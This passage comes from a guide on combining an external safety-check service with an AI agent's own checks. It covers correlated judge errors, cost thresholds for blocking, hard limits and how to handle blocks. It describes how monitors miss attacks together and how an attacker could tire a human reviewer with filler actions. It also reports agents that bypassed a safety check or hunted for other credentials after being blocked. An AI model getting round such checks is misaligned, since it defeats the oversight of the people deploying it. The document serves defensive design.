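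Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Language models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for the judged models' accuracy. A deployer should therefore ask which model a service's judge runs on, but should not assume that a different company's model will make different mistakes.

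Shared training data has a similar effect, since two classifiers trained on the same public attack datasets may both miss attacks those datasets lack. Checks that read the same text can also fail together, because a planted instruction that can mislead any language model may mislead both the agent and the judge. Claude Code withholds tool results from the judge, which should reduce this overlap, but Anthropic does not report how often its classifier and its scan of tool results fail together.

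Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The study estimates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

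Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a programming study in which a majority vote of five models achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the models' errors were independent.

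*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for agents. It tested checks on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of them harmful. Two judges running on Claude models each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Both judges missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

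Each judge missed 29 of the 59 actions that the other had missed (49%), while the rules missed only 7 of the 59 that one of the judges had missed (12%). Across all pairs of the three Claude judges in the study, the share of one judge's misses that the other also missed ranged from 45% to 83%, so the invented figure of 60% is realistic for two language models. A DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with one another.

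Some of this overlap arises because certain actions are hard for any model to judge. Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. A deployer doesn't need to know the exact share, because the missed calls cause the same damage whatever the explanation.

The result for rules needs more caution. The rules and the three main collections of test actions all come from AgentTrust, Yang's own checker. The rules missed 53% of the harmful cloud and infrastructure actions, which they were not written to cover. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most of the cases, the rules and judges overlapped much more. No attacker adapted to the checks, and Yang's statistical tests did not establish independence.

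The agent's model and its maker's classifier are usually both language models. An external service is therefore more likely to catch what they miss if it adds fixed rules and reputation records, rather than only another language model, as long as the rules cover the work the agent does.

### Measuring the overlap

The deployer can measure how much the two checks' misses overlap by running the same harmful test calls through both and counting how many each misses and how many both miss. The most useful figure is the share of the service's misses that the agent's own check also misses. In the invented example, the agent's own check misses about 20% of harmful calls overall, so a share near 20% would show no sign of overlap beyond chance, while 60% would show a lot.

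Some studies report a correlation instead. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks with miss rates p and q:

joint miss rate = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With miss rates of 10% and 20%, this becomes 2% + r × 12%, so a joint miss rate of 6% means a correlation of about 0.33. At most 10% of harmful calls can get past both checks, which limits the correlation to about 0.67. A correlation of 0.33 is therefore about halfway to complete overlap.

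Goel and colleagues build on an older measure, error consistency. It compares how often two checks are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. In the example, both checks are right on 76% of harmful calls and both are wrong on 6%, a total of 82%. By chance, this would happen on 74%. Error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, so here it is (82 − 74) / (100 − 74), or 0.31.

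The overlap between two models' errors varies too much from pair to pair for a published average to replace testing the specific pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. In four example pairs answering hard science questions, that share ranged from 2% to 47%.

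A deployer's estimate of how many of the service's misses the agent's own check also misses will be rough, because only the service's misses count towards it. If the service misses 30 of 300 attacks and the agent's own check misses 18 of those 30, the true share could lie between about 41% and 77%. The deployer can reject independence from this range but can't calculate the joint miss rate precisely.

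The deployer also has to decide whether an "ask" verdict, which sends an action for human review, counts as catching a harmful action. In Yang's study, a judge recorded as GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions if "ask" counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not. Counting it makes sense only if a person will review the action and is likely to refuse it.

For choosing between services, the number of extra harmful calls each would catch matters more than its own detection rate. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for review as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, so they made the combination no safer.

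The deployer should also measure false blocks with both checks running. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a chat model. Based on separate measurements of the safeguards, the predicted refusal rate for harmless test requests was 60%, but the combination refused 83%. The gap may be smaller for an agent with two checks that only return verdicts, because some of the seven safeguards alter the prompt or the model's behaviour.

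### When a call is worth blocking

A check's error rates don't determine whether to block, because that also depends on what each mistake costs. Let C be the cost of a false block, L the loss from a harmful call that runs, and p the probability that the call is harmful. Allowing the call has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Blocking is cheaper when:

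p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a false block costs $2 of somebody's time and a harmful call costs $5,000. Blocking a call then costs less on average than running it if the probability of harm is above 2 / 5,002, or 0.04%. Before any check, 0.1% of calls are harmful, so the agent should not run them unchecked. After the service allows a call, the probability falls to 0.01%, which is below the threshold, so the service's approval is enough to justify running the call.

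If a harmful call costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.002%, and the probability that a call is harmful after the external service allows it is five times that. If the agent's own check also allows the call, and the two checks' errors are independent, the probability drops almost exactly to the threshold. With the overlap in the example, it drops only to 0.006%, three times the threshold. The deployer then needs a reviewer with independent knowledge, or a hard limit that reduces the possible loss.

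The base rate is hard to measure, but the deployer only needs to know whether it is low enough. For a loss of $5,000, the service's allow verdict is enough if fewer than about one call in 250 is harmful. For a loss of $100,000, the limit is about one in 5,000. If the deployer reviews 3,000 ordinary calls and finds no harmful ones, the base rate is below about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That is low enough for the $5,000 loss but not for the $100,000 loss.

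Even in the first case, if attackers adapt and cut the service's detection rate to 50%, the probability of harm after an allow verdict rises to 0.05%, just above the 0.04% threshold.

To bring the probability down to 0.002% for the $100,000 call, a person would have to refuse about 80% of the harmful calls that the service had allowed. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed, so having a person review the raw command is not enough. Someone who phones a supplier on a known number to confirm its new bank details might well reach 80%.

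Asking people to approve every action can make them worse at refusing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested a language-model guard on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to judge. It weighted a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Under that weighting, the best policy was to send nearly every action to a person.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 questions. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when the guard sent only 64% of all actions. An attacker could also deliberately tire the reviewer with harmless filler actions. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 filler actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of getting a malicious action approved. The same filler had no effect when the guard sent only 26% of routine actions.

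The reviewer's fatigue was an assumption in the simulation, so these figures don't show how quickly real people tire. They still give the deployer a reason to ask the reviewer only about calls where the expected loss justifies asking.

### How a hard limit changes the calculation

A hard limit reduces L without changing the service's accuracy. Suppose the $100,000 loss is a payment to a fraudster. If the payment system caps the agent's total payments at $5,000 a day, a missed fraud can cost at most $5,000 that day. The threshold rises from 0.002% to 0.04%, so the service's "allow" verdict is enough again. Capping each payment at $5,000 instead would not work, because a deceived agent could make twenty payments.

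Other limits prevent one kind of damage. Anthropic's Claude Cowork can give the agent a folder where it can read and write files but not delete them. If a verdict wrongly allows a delete command, the command does no harm, but the agent could still overwrite a file with nonsense. The deployer therefore also needs saved versions of the files, and should calculate L from the worst action that is still possible.

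Limiting what an agent can do can also reduce the number of permission prompts. They fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that confined writes to the working folder and blocked network access by default.

### What to do with each combination

The table uses $5,000 as the possible loss for reversible actions and $100,000 for irreversible ones, with a false block costing $2 in both cases. The agent counts as objecting if its model declines the action or its maker's classifier blocks it.

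| Verdicts | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Both allow | Proceed and log it | Proceed if a hard limit caps the loss; otherwise have a person confirm the facts independently |
| Only the service blocks | Block, resubmit once with missing context, then ask a person | Block until a person who knows the case decides |
| Only the agent objects | Stop and let the agent find a safer step or ask the user | Stop until a person who knows the case decides |
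| Both object | Block and look for planted text | Block, end the session and investigate |
| No answer from the service | Proceed if the own check allows, log the gap and review it later | Hold, retry, then ask a person |

When only one check flags the call, the probability of harm is 1.6% or 1.8% (depending on which one), far above both thresholds. When the service returns no verdict and the agent's own check allows the call, the probability is 0.02%, which is half the threshold for the reversible action and ten times the threshold for the irreversible one.

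This way of handling missing answers assumes that failures are no more common on harmful calls than on harmless ones. If an attacker can cause a failure, for example by planting a very long document, a missing answer is evidence of harm. After several missing answers in a row, the deployer should hold reversible actions too.

If a tool's worst possible loss is below about $110, blocking on the service's verdict alone costs more in false blocks than it saves in prevented harm. The deployer can leave the service in monitor-only mode for that tool, or block only when the service and the agent's own checks both flag the action.

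A false block can also be the more expensive mistake. Suppose the agent needs to shut down a server that an attacker has broken into. The delay from a false block would cost $10,000, while a wrong shutdown could cost $5,000. The threshold is then 67%, so a block from the service alone should not stop the agent. The deployer can exempt that exact command in advance.

### An external allow never widens what the agent may do

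An allow verdict from the service should remove only the service's objection. The agent's permissions, hard limits and own checks should all still apply. In the invented example, an objection from the agent's own check raises the probability of harm to 14%. An allow verdict from the service then lowers it to 1.6%, which is still 16 times the base rate. If that verdict cancelled the agent's objection, another 8 harmful calls would run.

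The service may also lack information about the agent's permissions, so it could find nothing suspicious in a payment even if the agent isn't allowed to make payments at all.

Older access-control systems follow the same principle. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, an action may need approval from several policies at once, and an explicit denial in any of them overrides the approvals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules before ask and allow rules, and the first match decides. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook can block a tool even when the user has switched off permission prompts, but a hook's approval cannot override a deny rule.

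Some developers want an "allow" verdict from an outside service to be enough to skip the agent's own permission prompt. In the Cursor forum thread, ragnoroct asked for hooks that could override the tool's stored permissions, so that a project could automatically approve suitable commands as well as block risky ones. The request is reasonable because needless prompts tire people, and an accurate service could eliminate some of them.

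A deployer can set a standing rule that skips the prompt for a particular tool whenever the service allows the call. The figures in the example support such a rule when the possible loss is $5,000. The permission comes from the deployer, who has considered the loss and can withdraw the rule. Deny rules, hard limits and the agent's own objections still apply.

The principle also limits the damage if the service fails. An attacker who deceives or breaks into the service can remove one check. If the service could grant permissions, the same attacker could give the agent access to tools and data that the deployer had withheld.

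### The agent may not overrule a block by itself

Agents sometimes treat a refusal as a technical obstacle. Anthropic describes a case where a safety check stopped a software release and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching the system for other credentials. Claude Code therefore instructs the agent not to work around a block, and it also checks the next call the agent tries.

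There is a serious argument for letting the agent decide. Of the 1,012 calls that only the service blocks in the invented example, 994 are harmless, so an agent that overruled all of these blocks would be right 98% of the time. The agent may also have information that the service lacks, such as an earlier message in which the user named the recipient.

An agent that overruled all 1,012 blocks would be right 98% of the time, but it would save only $1,988 in false blocks and let through 18 harmful calls, which would cost $90,000 at $5,000 each. The 98% already reflects the agent's judgement, because its own check had allowed all of these calls. Asking the same model again in the same conversation adds little, particularly since Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own proposed actions too leniently in that setting. If planted text is steering the agent, its reasons for overruling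 the block may come from the attacker.

When the service wrongly blocks a call, the better response is to give it the missing context. The agent can point to the evidence, but the deployer's software should retrieve the original and verify its source before resubmitting the call. For example, if the user named the recipient an hour ago, the software can add that message from its own record of the conversation. The agent's summary is a poor substitute because it may repeat a false claim from a document.

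The software should resubmit a call only once, since every further attempt gives an attacker another chance. If the same missing fact causes repeated blocks, it should be added to the service's policy. Claude Code's own classifier, for comparison, trusts only the current code repository by default, but users can add their organisation's other repositories, storage and internal services.

If the service still blocks the call, a person should decide. They should see the exact action, the service's reason and the disputed fact in plain language, and their approval should cover only that call. Their approval should not lift a hard limit, which an administrator can change separately if it is wrong. When the call would send money or confidential data outside the organisation, someone other than the user who requested it should decide, because a deceived user will probably approve it.

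In the example, the service alone blocks about one call in 100, or two in a session of 200 calls. If added context resolves nine out of ten of these blocks, a person gets about one question every five sessions. An unattended agent can skip the blocked call, finish the work that doesn't depend on it, and report the block at the end.
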